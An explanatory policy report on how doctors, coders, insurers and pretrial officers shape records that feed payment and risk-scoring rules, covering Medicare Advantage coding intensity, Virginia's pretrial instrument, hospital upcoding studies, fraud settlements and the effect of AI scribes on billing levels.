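# How professionals alter records once records feed clinical and legal algorithms

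## How records become scores, and the ways a record can change

Doctors, medical coders, pretrial officers and caseworkers keep records on the people they deal with, and fixed procedures turn many of those records into decisions. Such procedures can set an insurer's payment for a patient, a hospital's quality rating, a place on a transplant list, a drug sentence or a defendant's risk level. In this report, a record is anything a professional enters about a person or a case, such as a diagnosis code, a clinical note, the weight of a drug or an answer on an assessment form. A scoring rule is the procedure that converts the record into a result. It may be a trained statistical model or a simple points table. The rule uses only what is in the record, and the people who write the record often know which entries lead to a favorable result.

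### From a doctor's visit to a payment

A clinical record goes through several steps before it affects payment. A doctor sees the patient and writes a note, a coder translates the note into standard diagnosis codes, the practice sends the codes to the insurer on a claim, and the payer computes a score from them. Medicare Advantage works this way. In this branch of Medicare, the US federal health program for older and disabled people, private insurers cover each member for a fixed sum. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, describes the last step. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, combines weights for age, sex and diagnoses into a risk score and pays insurers more for members with higher scores. Adjusting payments this way is called risk adjustment.

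The doctor has the first and greatest influence on the codes, because they must be based on what the doctor wrote. Software now sometimes writes the first draft of the notes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that an AI scribe records the conversation and produces a summary for the clinician to check. The report cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

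The coder comes next and follows rules that concern documentation more than medicine. Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the national rulebook, a doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough for the code, regardless of the clinical criteria behind the statement. Other staff may supply certain details, so a dietitian can record body mass index (weight relative to height), but the doctor must diagnose obesity.

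When a note is unclear, the coder can send the doctor a question, called a query, which can considerably influence what the doctor records. *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), from AHIMA and ACDIS, two professional associations for records and documentation staff, rules out queries that steer the doctor toward an answer or mention payment or quality ratings. A query may be titled "respiratory status" but not "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure", because the second title supplies the diagnosis. The guidelines also cover outside vendors and the automatic prompts in record software, but they are professional guidance, not law.

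The insurer can then add codes. It may give members a health risk assessment, a questionnaire that can produce diagnoses nobody treated that year. It may also have reviewers, sometimes with AI tools, search medical charts for conditions missing from the claims. According to KFF, chart reviews add codes that raise the payment for one in six members. CMS does not write any of these entries, but it decides which ones count toward payment. Starting with the 2027 payment year, it will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a visit.

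### From an arrest to a recommendation

Virginia's pretrial risk form is a legal counterpart with a public manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021). After an arrest, a pretrial officer from a local agency that advises the court on bail interviews the defendant, checks criminal records and answers eight questions on the form. Software adds up the points (14 at most) and converts the total into one of six risk levels. A table called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer also enters a recommendation, and the judge decides.

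The charge affects the result in two ways. A felony drug, theft or fraud charge adds three points, and the charge category also determines which column of the table applies. Whoever settles the charge has therefore shaped the result before the pretrial officer arrives. Jail staff also affect whether a defendant gets a score, because they arrange the interview it requires. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a study based on interviews with 74 people in the pretrial system, reports that some officers suspected jail staff of falsely saying defendants had declined interviews, to avoid the trouble of arranging them. The pretrial officer has the most discretion on two questions, employment and history of drug abuse. The officer may also depart openly from the Praxis by giving a written reason, as long as the agency as a whole follows it at least 85 percent of the time.

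A single answer on the form can change the recommendation. Suppose a man faces a violent misdemeanor charge. He is on supervised probation (2 points), has another charge pending (2), has a criminal record (2), has missed court twice (1) and has two violent convictions (1). His 8 points put him in level 4, for which the table recommends release under supervision. If the officer also marks him unemployed, he has 9 points and moves to level 5, for which the table recommends detention. The form counts someone as employed if they work "regularly and consistently" for at least 20 hours a week, so an officer could reasonably mark a man who lives on odd jobs either way.

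Virginia is phasing this form out. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025), three pilot agencies have switched to the Public Safety Assessment, which needs no interview, and the department expects statewide use by the end of 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026) has since moved the defendant interview from officers' required duties to their optional ones. These changes remove some judgment calls, but somebody still has to decide, for instance, which past offenses count as violent. Riley found that localities using the assessment in another state interpreted the same risk factors differently.

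### Four ways to the same higher score

KFF gives the example of an invented Medicare Advantage patient, Mr. Smith, who is 73 and has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $10,943 a year with those conditions coded, and $12,911, or 18 percent more, if morbid obesity is coded too. Doctors commonly use that diagnosis from a body mass index of 40, or from 35 in someone with a related illness such as diabetes, so Mr. Smith would qualify at 35. CMS can tell from the higher score that the diagnosis is on file, but not how it got there. The histories below are all possible.

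Suppose Mr. Smith has had a body mass index of 38 for years. The nurse recorded it at every visit, but the doctor never recorded a diagnosis of obesity because it didn't affect his treatment. A reviewer notices the missing diagnosis, and the doctor adds it at the next visit. This is **more complete recording**, in which a doctor makes a true entry that they would previously have left out.

Or say his index was 34, and the doctor puts him on insulin, which often causes weight gain. By autumn his index is 36. This is **genuine change**, because his treatment and his body have changed and the record correctly shows both. The change is unwelcome here, but in other settings it is what the scoring rule was meant to bring about, as when a hospital prevents more infections.

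Suppose instead that his index stays at 33, but a prompt pops up in the record software and the doctor, running late, clicks yes. This is **misreporting**, an entry that does not match the facts, whether the doctor was greedy, careless or honestly mistaken. If the false entry also pays more, it is usually called upcoding. The coder who processes it may have followed every rule, since the doctor's statement is sufficient.

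**Selective omission** is harder to classify, because a record can mislead even when everything in it is true. Heart failure can make the body hold fluid. Suppose Mr. Smith measures 36 while swollen and 33 once treatment has drained the fluid, but only the first figure reaches the summary used to support the diagnosis. The summary is accurate line by line but gives the reader a false picture. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) treats the general problem, with people who hide bad test scores as an example. People withhold different data when the scoring rule changes, so an analyst who treats the gaps as accidental will misjudge them.

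Computer scientists call the study of such behavior strategic classification, and they mostly divide the behavior into gaming and improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as an action that changes the classification but not the true condition, and improvement as one that changes both. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) makes the same distinction and counts cosmetic edits to a résumé as gaming. Neither category suits the Mr. Smith whose index had been 38 all along. His score rose and his body did not change, which is gaming by the definition, yet his file is now more accurate. The definitions fit a person embellishing an application better than they fit a professional whose file was incomplete.

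Real cases are harder still to sort. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), earlier methods for separating manipulation from improvement require knowledge of the field that is often unavailable in practice. For Mr. Smith, that knowledge would be his weight on a given day, which a claims database does not normally hold.

Distinguishing these changes matters because their consequences differ. More complete recording may give a model better data. A genuine change in the facts being recorded can make the model out of date even when every entry is accurate. Misreporting makes the record differ from the facts, and collecting more records of the same kind will not correct that.

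Even true additions to a record can make a score inaccurate if the scoring rule's weights were estimated from people whose records list fewer diagnoses. CMS estimates its weights from patients in traditional Medicare, the government-run branch, where doctors need only the codes that support the services they bill. Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses for equally sick people, so, KFF explains, the payments they receive exceed what those patients should cost. Coding intensity refers to how many diagnoses, and how severe, appear in the records of patients of equal health. KFF rightly calls high coding intensity "not necessarily fraudulent," so the size of an overpayment is a poor measure of how many entries are false.

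### Why people change what they write

Money is the most obvious motive, and it often affects the record indirectly. The insurer or hospital earns more for each added code, while the doctor sees a query or a prompt. Ratings create a similar incentive. Many quality measures compare patients' outcomes with how sick they were at the start, so recording more illness at the start makes the same outcomes look better. AHIMA and ACDIS forbid queries from mentioning payment or quality measures, presumably because either can bias the doctor's answer.

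Some professionals alter records to help others, with nothing to gain for themselves. A doctor may shade a note to get a patient a treatment that the insurer would otherwise refuse. Trying to help someone can also mean being stricter with them. Several officers Riley interviewed thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, whatever the tool recommended. Other officers were afraid of blame. One recommended against bond in rape cases so that, if the defendant attacked someone else, "it can't come back on pretrial." These officers were departing from the tool's recommendation, mostly on the record. Riley uses the word "override" both for this and for the quieter practice of changing the inputs, and found moral, political and professional reasons behind both.

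Workload gets less attention than greed as a motive, but it may well explain a fair number of altered records. The jail staff who allegedly reported refusals wanted less work. US clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administrative tasks, according to GAO, and a clinician at the end of a long week may sign a drafted note without reading it closely. A person's motive doesn't reliably show what kind of change they made. Financial incentives lead people to record true diagnoses as well as false ones, and a doctor who lies to help a patient has still misreported.

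### Input, training outcome, yardstick

The damage an altered record does depends partly on its role. It can be an input that the rule uses to score a case, like Mr. Smith's codes or the pretrial officer's answers. It can be the outcome that a model learns to predict from past cases. Or it can be the standard that somebody later uses to check whether the scores were good.

Virginia's form weights each question by how well it predicted pretrial failure, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The state also judges its pretrial agencies by similar events. For fiscal 2025, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reported that 93 percent of people who completed supervision had no court order issued against them for failing to appear, and that 96 percent did not have their bail revoked over a new arrest. Officials write those records too. An arrest that doesn't lead to revocation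 does not lower the second figure, so the measure depends on the habits of courts and officers as well as the conduct of defendants.

On the same screen as the scored answers, the officer also enters "research factors," such as prior convictions and missed court dates, which the state keeps to validate the tool later. The software checks that the two sets agree, which should catch typing errors but not a mistake the officer made in both places.

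A record's role can also change over time. The Medicare Advantage payment model now uses insurers' diagnosis codes as inputs, but not to set its weights. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes CMS's work on a version whose weights would be set using the insurers' own data. Any extra coding would then affect the weights as well as the scores. CMS had said the change could start as early as 2027, but did not propose it for that year.

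### The record that nobody wrote

Measuring how far an incentive has changed a record requires knowing what the same professional would have written about the same person without it, and nobody has that record. For example, MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) defines coding intensity by comparing a person's score in Medicare Advantage with the score the same person would have had in traditional Medicare. Because no one is in both at the same time, analysts have to estimate the missing score, and their estimates depend heavily on the method. MedPAC's *Estimating Medicare Advantage coding intensity and favorable selection* (2024) reports that an alternative method gave estimates double those from the commission's own.

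Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from comparing records from before a payment, rating or threshold existed with records from afterward, ideally alongside a similar group that the new rule did not affect. If diagnoses jump in the month the rule changes, and only where it applies, a sudden rise in illness is an unlikely explanation. To find out whether the new entries are true, someone still has to review the charts or examine the patients.

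## Diagnoses that set payments to Medicare Advantage insurers

MedPAC projects that the government will pay Medicare Advantage insurers $615 billion in 2026. Researchers studying Medicare Advantage have a good comparison group for estimating the missing record, because about 45 percent of eligible people stay in traditional Medicare, where doctors use the same diagnosis codes but earn their money mostly by the procedure.

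### What one diagnosis is worth

CMS pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate comes mostly from the insurer's bid, its estimate of what a person of average health will cost. The average patient in traditional Medicare has a score of 1.0, so the insurer receives 20 percent more for a member with a score of 1.2.

To calculate the score, CMS first sorts diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories, which are groups of related illnesses that cost about the same to treat. Each category has a weight, and CMS adds the weights to an amount for age, sex and circumstances such as disability. Some categories are ranked by severity. Chronic kidney disease has four, and CMS counts only the most severe one on file, so recording a worse stage raises the score just as recording a new disease does. CMS also pays extra for some combinations, such as diabetes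 with congestive heart failure (Dowd, 2025, *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*).

A diagnosis counts toward payment if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician (including by video), and if the medical record supports it. Each year's diagnoses determine the next year's payments. Diagnoses do not carry over, so someone has to record even an incurable illness every year.

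In KFF's example, adding morbid obesity to Mr. Smith's file raises the payment to his insurer by $1,968 a year. An older MedPAC example, in 2022 dollars, starts with $6,726 for the age and sex of an 80-year-old man who was not on Medicaid. Uncomplicated diabetes added $1,284, bringing the payment to $8,010. Vascular disease, if recorded, added another $3,620, raising the payment 45 percent to $11,630. Across the 20 most common diagnosis categories, the average addition is about $3,400 a year.

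### Where the extra codes come from

Insurers mostly depend on others to see patients, so they have developed ways to get diagnoses from doctors and old files. An insurer can search past claims and prescriptions for hints (insulin suggests diabetes) and send the doctor a form listing the suspected conditions. The doctor confirms and records them at a visit, and the insurer pays for each completed form or each code. Other insurers pay medical groups a percentage of the insurer's revenue, so a higher risk score also raises the doctors' income. MedPAC mentions one company that reportedly offers bonuses and uses a dashboard to compare its physician groups by the chronic conditions they find.

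Ownership seems to strengthen these incentives. MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. Their patients' risk scores rose 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. The patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, so they were probably not getting much sicker, though these findings don't show whether the added diagnoses were true.

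Health risk assessments and chart reviews are the two sources of diagnoses that MedPAC can count. It looked for conditions that appeared in one of these in 2022 but in no other record of care from a doctor or hospital that year.

| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one paying condition found this way | 7.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Paying conditions found | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
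| Of these, conditions with no other record of care that year | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Payments for those conditions in 2023 | $15 billion | $24 billion |

MedPAC's combined figure is about $34 billion, which is less than the sum of the two separate figures, presumably because some codes fall under both headings. That is about half of all the extra coding in Medicare Advantage that year. About 80 percent of the money from assessments came from annual wellness visits and introductory checkups. Home visits, which get most of the bad press, brought in roughly $3 billion.

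The Department of Justice alleged that Matrix, a company that insurers hired to assess members at home, reported seven chronic conditions, including rheumatoid arthritis and atrial fibrillation, without enough information to support them. According to its June 2026 press release, *Matrix, HealthFair, and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M*, frequently no other clinician who saw the patient had made the same diagnosis that year, in the two years before or in the two years after. A condition that goes untreated for a year may still be real, as with mild kidney disease that a doctor is only monitoring, but five years without another clinician diagnosing it is harder to explain. The government also alleged that staff at HealthFair, which examined people on buses and was later bought by Matrix, diagnosed heart failure and irregular heartbeat even when the heart tests they had just run contradicted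 the diagnosis. Both companies settled, with no determination of liability.

Chart reviews have a different weakness: reviewers may look only for codes to add. Several lawsuits against insurers allege that reviewers searched charts for missing diagnoses but did not check whether the codes already submitted were right. According to MedPAC, some insurers and vendors also appear to use AI to pick out the charts most likely to produce revenue, which makes the search even more selective. Even if every added diagnosis were correct, the file as a whole could still overstate how sick patients are, because nobody looked for incorrect codes to remove.

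### Following the county average

Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, measured the extra coding by looking at everyone on Medicare in a county together. Comparing average risk scores in private and traditional Medicare cannot measure it, because different people choose each branch, and private members with higher scores may be sicker.

Suppose everybody in a county would average 1.0 in traditional Medicare, and private insurers' coding adds an amount ρ to the score of anyone who joins them. If a share θ of the county's Medicare population is in private plans, then

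average score in the county = 1.0 + ρ × θ

When healthy people move to a private plan, the average risk score in each branch of Medicare changes, but the county's average would stay the same if both branches coded alike. It rises only if people pick up extra diagnoses by moving. With ρ at 0.064, a county's average rises from 1.0128 to 1.0192 when private enrollment goes from 20 to 30 percent. The slope of the line relating the county's average to private enrollment therefore gives the coding difference for the people who moved.

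Geruso and Layton used a change in the law that made private enrollment grow much faster in some counties than in others. In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs, but only through private insurers, who could bundle the drug benefit with Medicare Advantage. Private enrollment doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011. Using data on 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, Geruso and Layton related each county's average score to the share of its Medicare beneficiaries in private plans that year and the year before, controlling for permanent differences between counties and for national trends.

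They found that a rise of 10 percentage points in private enrollment raised the average score by 0.64 percent of the national mean a year later. A member's score was therefore about 6.4 percent higher in a private plan than it would have been in traditional Medicare. When they included two years of lags, the difference reached 8.7 percent by the second year. For real illness to explain the 6.4 percent difference, 39 percent of people on Medicare in an affected county would have had to develop diabetes.

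The payment rules help distinguish a coding effect from an influx of sick people. Someone who moves to a private plan in January keeps a score based on the previous year's diagnoses, which doctors in traditional Medicare recorded. A coding effect should therefore appear a year late, while an influx of sick people might appear at once. Scores did not change in the first year. Geruso and Layton also used data that insurers do not report and found that private enrollment did not grow where people were aging, dying or getting cancer at higher rates.

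The effect was larger where insurers had closer ties to doctors. Scores were about 16 percent higher than in traditional Medicare in plans that doctors or hospitals owned, and about 6 percent higher in other plans. These figures are the ends of the range reported in *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton 2020). The economists acknowledge that provider-owned plans may differ in other ways too.

They then used a separate method on insurance claims from Massachusetts, following people from the commercial plans they had before 65 into Medicare. During the three years before 65, scores moved in parallel for people who would later choose Medicare Advantage and those who would choose traditional Medicare. Three years after 65, the Medicare Advantage group's scores had risen about 10 percent relative to the other group's. The average relative increase over the whole period after enrollment was 4.7 to 5.8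 percent. The sample covers only one state and people in their mid-sixties, and its traditional Medicare group includes only people who bought a supplementary policy, but the effect is in the same direction as in the county results.

None of this evidence measures false entries. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from extra diagnostic services that patients value to outright fraud. Dowd notes that the word has several meanings and quotes a RAND Corporation definition that is also based on whether the coding would differ if payment did not depend on it. The county design measures coding intensity well for its period, and puts the cost at about $10.2 billion a year before any correction by CMS.

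### Fourteen percent more

MedPAC makes a new estimate every year. In its March 2026 report, it projects that Medicare will spend 14 percent, or $76 billion, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Only part of this has to do with what anyone writes down. About $57 billion comes from favorable selection, meaning that people who cost less than their risk scores predict tend to choose private plans. Coding accounts for $22 billion. (The two add up to slightly more than $76 billion because insurers would otherwise cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

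MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage members' risk scores will be about 10 percent higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. By law, CMS must cut all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9 percent to offset extra coding. That cut lowers a score of 1.10 to about 1.04, and the remaining 4 percent is worth $22 billion. A 9.3 percent cut would eliminate the average difference. CMS can cut more than the minimum but has never done so.

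However, an average correction suits very few insurers. In 2024, the ten largest insurers' coding ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 percent above it. Among insurers of all sizes, eight were more than 20 percent above it. About half of the insurers, with 16 percent of members, coded so lightly that the cut left them worse off than if CMS had made no correction.

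Heavier coding puts pressure even on insurers that don't want to do it, because their competitors can spend part of the extra money on benefits that attract members, such as dental care and lower copayments. MedPAC gives an example of three plans covering identical people who cost $900 a month. A plan with an average risk score of 0.97 has $15 a month per member for extra benefits. A rival that codes more heavily and reaches 1.03 has $52. A third plan, with the lower score but a top quality rating that earns it a bonus, has $49, slightly less than the plan that codes more heavily.

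### The insurers' case

Insurers reply that they are recording illnesses their members really have, and that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out many of the same illnesses. MedPAC accepts much of this and lists more complete documentation as one cause of the gap, alongside fraud. It also says the available data are often not enough to separate the causes.

The government can overpay an insurer even when the insurer's records are accurate, if doctors in traditional Medicare leave diagnoses out of theirs. Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost $8,000 each, except that 100 of them have an illness that adds $2,000. The total is $8.2 million. If doctors record the illness for only 50 of the 100, those 50 cost $10,000 each in the data, and the other 950 average about $8,105 because they include the 50 unrecorded patients. CMS sets its rates from these averages. An insurer that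 covers the same 1,000 people and correctly records all 100 cases then collects $10,000 for each of the 100 and $8,105 for each of the other 900, or about $8,295,000. The government has overpaid by about $95,000.

The insurers' argument is therefore a good defense against an accusation of fraud, but it does little to justify the payments. CMS had planned to reduce what insurers owe after chart audits, to allow for the looser documentation in traditional Medicare, but dropped the plan in 2023. Humana sued, making a version of the insurers' argument. A federal court in Texas struck down the new audit rule on procedural grounds in September 2025, and CMS filed notice of appeal.

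A more serious objection is that Medicare Advantage members might really be sicker. MedPAC assumes that groups alike in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution are equally sick on average, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. Evidence from outside the payment system only partly supports this assumption. Oseran and colleagues, whose 2025 study MedPAC summarizes, used laboratory results and medical records to find out who had certain conditions. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high blood fats and chronic kidney disease were not. However, another 2025 study that MedPAC cites found that, in the payment data, insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often than traditional Medicare did.

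Sicker members therefore do not explain the gap for obesity and kidney disease. But the comparison can't show whose records are wrong. If doctors in traditional Medicare failed to code obesity in half of their obese patients and private insurers coded it in all of theirs, the same gap would appear.

MedPAC has also tested its assumption by adding further characteristics, which changed the estimate little. As another test, it compared the results with those of its earlier method, and the two were similar for 2007 through 2021. Most other researchers' estimates are higher, which gives little support to insurers who think MedPAC exaggerates. Jacobs and Layton studied people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans and estimated the difference at 18.6 percent in 2021. Kronick and colleagues applied MedPAC's approach to different data and estimated 17.4 percent for the same year.

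One fair objection is that MedPAC's estimate changes. In March 2025 MedPAC projected that coding would raise risk scores by about 16 percent that year, but a year later it put the 2025 figure at about 12 percent. Nearly all of the revision came from new data, which showed that coding was growing more slowly than expected and that a new payment model had a larger effect than expected. I would not put much weight on the difference between $22 billion and, say, $30 billion, but the facts would have to be very different to support an estimate of zero.

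### When a code loses its value

UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) quotes Geruso as calling for "attaching less importance in the payment formulas" to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate. CMS later did much the same with version 28 of its payment model, which set a third of each payment in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026.

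Version 28 removes or limits the weights of diagnoses that private insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. Angina, a type of chest pain, no longer counts toward payment. The insurance contracts with the heaviest coding had reported it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Insurers also reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare and complicated diabetes far more often. CMS gave all the diabetes categories the same weight, so insurers no longer receive more for a more severe form. This approach also reduces payments for patients who really have the costlier illness.

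MedPAC calculates that coding would have raised 2024 scores by about 18 percent under the old model and about 9 percent under the new one. The insurers that coded most heavily generally saw the largest reductions. But three insurers with similar increases under the old model, between 14.5 and 14.9 percent, had increases of 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under the new one. They had evidently reached nearly the same total with different codes, only some of which CMS had devalued.

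MedPAC scored the same diagnoses under both models, and doctors and insurers had recorded them in 2023, before the new weights took effect. The comparison therefore shows how much of the extra coding was in the devalued codes, but not whether people later stopped recording those codes or switched to ones that still paid. When CMS removed some heavily coded diagnoses in an earlier revision, between 2014 and 2016, MedPAC saw coding intensity grow faster during the changeover. Its projection for 2026 does not explicitly allow for a similar response. In a January fact sheet, CMS (2026) expected the coding trend to raise scores by another 2.45 percent in 2027.

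CMS proposed a further update of the model for 2027 but confirmed in April that it had not adopted it (CMS, 2026). According to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*, the agency also kept the cut for extra coding at the 5.9 percent minimum. CMS is going ahead with the exclusion of unlinked chart reviews, except for members who switch insurers. Assessments done at a visit still count, as do chart reviews that an insurer can link to a visit.

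### What the settlements establish

The False Claims Act lets the government, or a whistleblower acting on its behalf, sue over false claims for federal money. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with its own medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million to settle such a case. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the government's allegations, which cover 2009 to 2018. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add these to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for doctors and clinics, singled out those who fell short, and tied bonuses to the results. The government also alleged that some Kaiser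 doctors objected and that its compliance office flagged the practice in audits.

Kaiser said in a statement that the agreement "contains no admission of wrongdoing" and concerns past documentation practices, according to the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026). No court decided whether the allegations were true.

The alleged changes were of more than one kind. The government's main complaint was that many added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit in question, which breaks the payment rules whether or not the patient had the condition. A doctor who adds a real but untreated condition to an old note misrepresents the visit, even though the diagnosis is true. Ronda Osinek, a whistleblower who had trained Kaiser's doctors in coding, also alleged that some of the conditions did not exist, according to KFF Health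 News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. The settlement amount does not show how many diagnoses were of each kind.

The Villages Health System runs primary care clinics for a large retirement community in Florida. In December 2024, it reported to the health department's inspector general that it had submitted invalid diagnosis codes to several insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Villages Health reaches $541M False Claims Act settlement with DOJ*. In August 2026, it agreed to pay $541.5 million. This settlement also included no determination of liability, according to RISE Health's *Chart amendments and plan repayment sit at the center*. But it is better evidence than a settlement in which the defendant concedes nothing, because the company itself said the codes were invalid.

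Other cases involve inaccurate codes that were allegedly never withdrawn. Independence Blue Cross, an insurer in Philadelphia, agreed in October 2026 to pay $22.5 million over allegations that it did not withdraw inaccurate diagnoses from 2017 to 2021 (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*). The AIDS Healthcare Foundation settled for $1.44 million the same month. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) describes the allegation as submitting false or invalid codes or failing to delete them. An insurer can end up with a false record this way without anyone intending to create one. If a clerk picks the wrong code and the payment goes up, nobody has much reason to check the code again.

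## Hospital and clinic billing codes before and after AI scribes

A Medicare Advantage insurer needs each diagnosis recorded only once a year, but a hospital or clinic that bills by the stay or visit can earn more from the wording of every note. AI tools now draft many of those notes.

### The words that raise a bill

US insurers pay a fixed price for most hospital stays. The price depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group, or DRG, which the hospital assigns mainly by the illness or operation that brought the patient in. (Germany has a similar system, in which a newborn's recorded birth weight can decide the group.) Many groups have two or three tiers. A single secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity moves the stay into a better-paid tier, and a single "major" one moves it higher still, because such patients usually need more care.

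When a man loses blood during bowel surgery, the surgeon may write "anemia" or "acute blood loss anemia" in his record. The longer phrase lets the coder enter code D62, which counts as a complication. If the surgeon writes only "anemia," the stay remains in its payment tier, and the coder can only query the surgeon.

Doctors bill office visits at up to five levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. A note that reads "diabetes stable, continue metformin" normally supports level 3. A doctor who also reviews the patient's high blood pressure and renews that prescription can bill level 4, but only if the note records this work. Each level carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), which payers multiply by a dollar rate. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) gives 1.30 units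 of physician work for a level 3 visit by a returning patient and 2.80 for level 5.

### Hospitals before AI

Hospitals were moving patients into higher-paying billing groups long before AI scribes. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Leemore Dafny (2005) studied a change Medicare made in 1988. Until then, a patient could qualify for the higher-paying group of a pair by having complications or by being 70 or older. Medicare dropped the age rule and reset the prices, which widened the price gap between the two groups far more for some illnesses than for others. The new prices affected 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Dafny found that hospitals shifted patients into the higher-paying group most where the gap had widened most, and that for-profit hospitals responded most strongly. There was little sign that hospitals treated those patients more intensively. Dafny estimated the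 extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year.

Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner's *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004) tracked billing for pneumonia and other respiratory infections from 1989 to 1996. The share of these patients billed in the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. A general rise in severe pneumonia would be unlikely to explain such large differences by ownership. Because the study used billing data, it measures coding intensity, not false entries, but it shows that billed severity could rise substantially without AI.

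### From a conversation to a higher level

An AI scribe can raise a bill most simply by writing a fuller note. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinic technology at the FMOL Health system, says that burned-out doctors often write only enough to justify billing a level 3 visit, even when the visit was more complex. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Charles Frazier of Riverside Health, a Virginia hospital system, gives the example of a doctor who discusses a patient's history of COPD, a chronic lung disease, and later forgets to write it down.

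The scribe will probably include the COPD, but that doesn't always justify a higher billing level. A condition counts only if the doctor dealt with it at the visit, and a passing remark about an inhaler can look much like a treatment decision in a well-written note.

Many tools also suggest codes, or prompt the doctor to confirm a condition that appears in test results or old notes. Confirming a doubtful diagnosis may then take one click, the same as confirming a real one that had been forgotten. Abridge, the scribe that Aslim and colleagues studied, draws on earlier notes and existing diagnoses as well as the conversation, so its draft may include a condition that did not come up at the visit. Physicians in the study left 80 to 90 percent of the generated text unchanged, perhaps because the drafts were good or because the physicians were in a hurry.

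A doctor who spends less time typing can also see more patients. That raises revenue without changing the billing level of any visit, so a study that reports only revenue can't isolate the effect on coding.

Vendors of AI scribes have noticed that their customers want help with billing. Earlier marketing mostly promised to save doctors time, but Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, quote a funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare promised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance." *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' comments, found that many clinicians also liked the coding support and the wording that satisfies payers, though several doubted the tools let them see more patients.

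### Office visits after scribes arrived

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the data company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. Trilliant used insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 to calculate the share of office visits billed at the top two levels. It reports that the share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points among new patients, though its figures for the individual systems range from 13.5 to 19.5. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent. Among returning patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

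It is hard to attribute much of this increase to scribes. Trilliant did not compare the six systems with systems that lack scribes, and it does not say when the six adopted them. Adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, and the 2021 change in billing rules could have raised levels by itself. Levels were rising elsewhere too. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant found that level 4 visits by returning patients at physician offices rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That figure covers only one level, so it can't be subtracted from the increases at the six systems, but a good part of those increases would probably have happened without scribes.

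Trilliant's breakdown by type of illness is a little more useful because it starts in 2021, when the new rules were already in force. By 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the top two levels had risen in every category, including by about 2 percentage points for ear and skin conditions and 16 for a catch-all category that includes checkups. However, doctors may still have been adjusting to the new rules.

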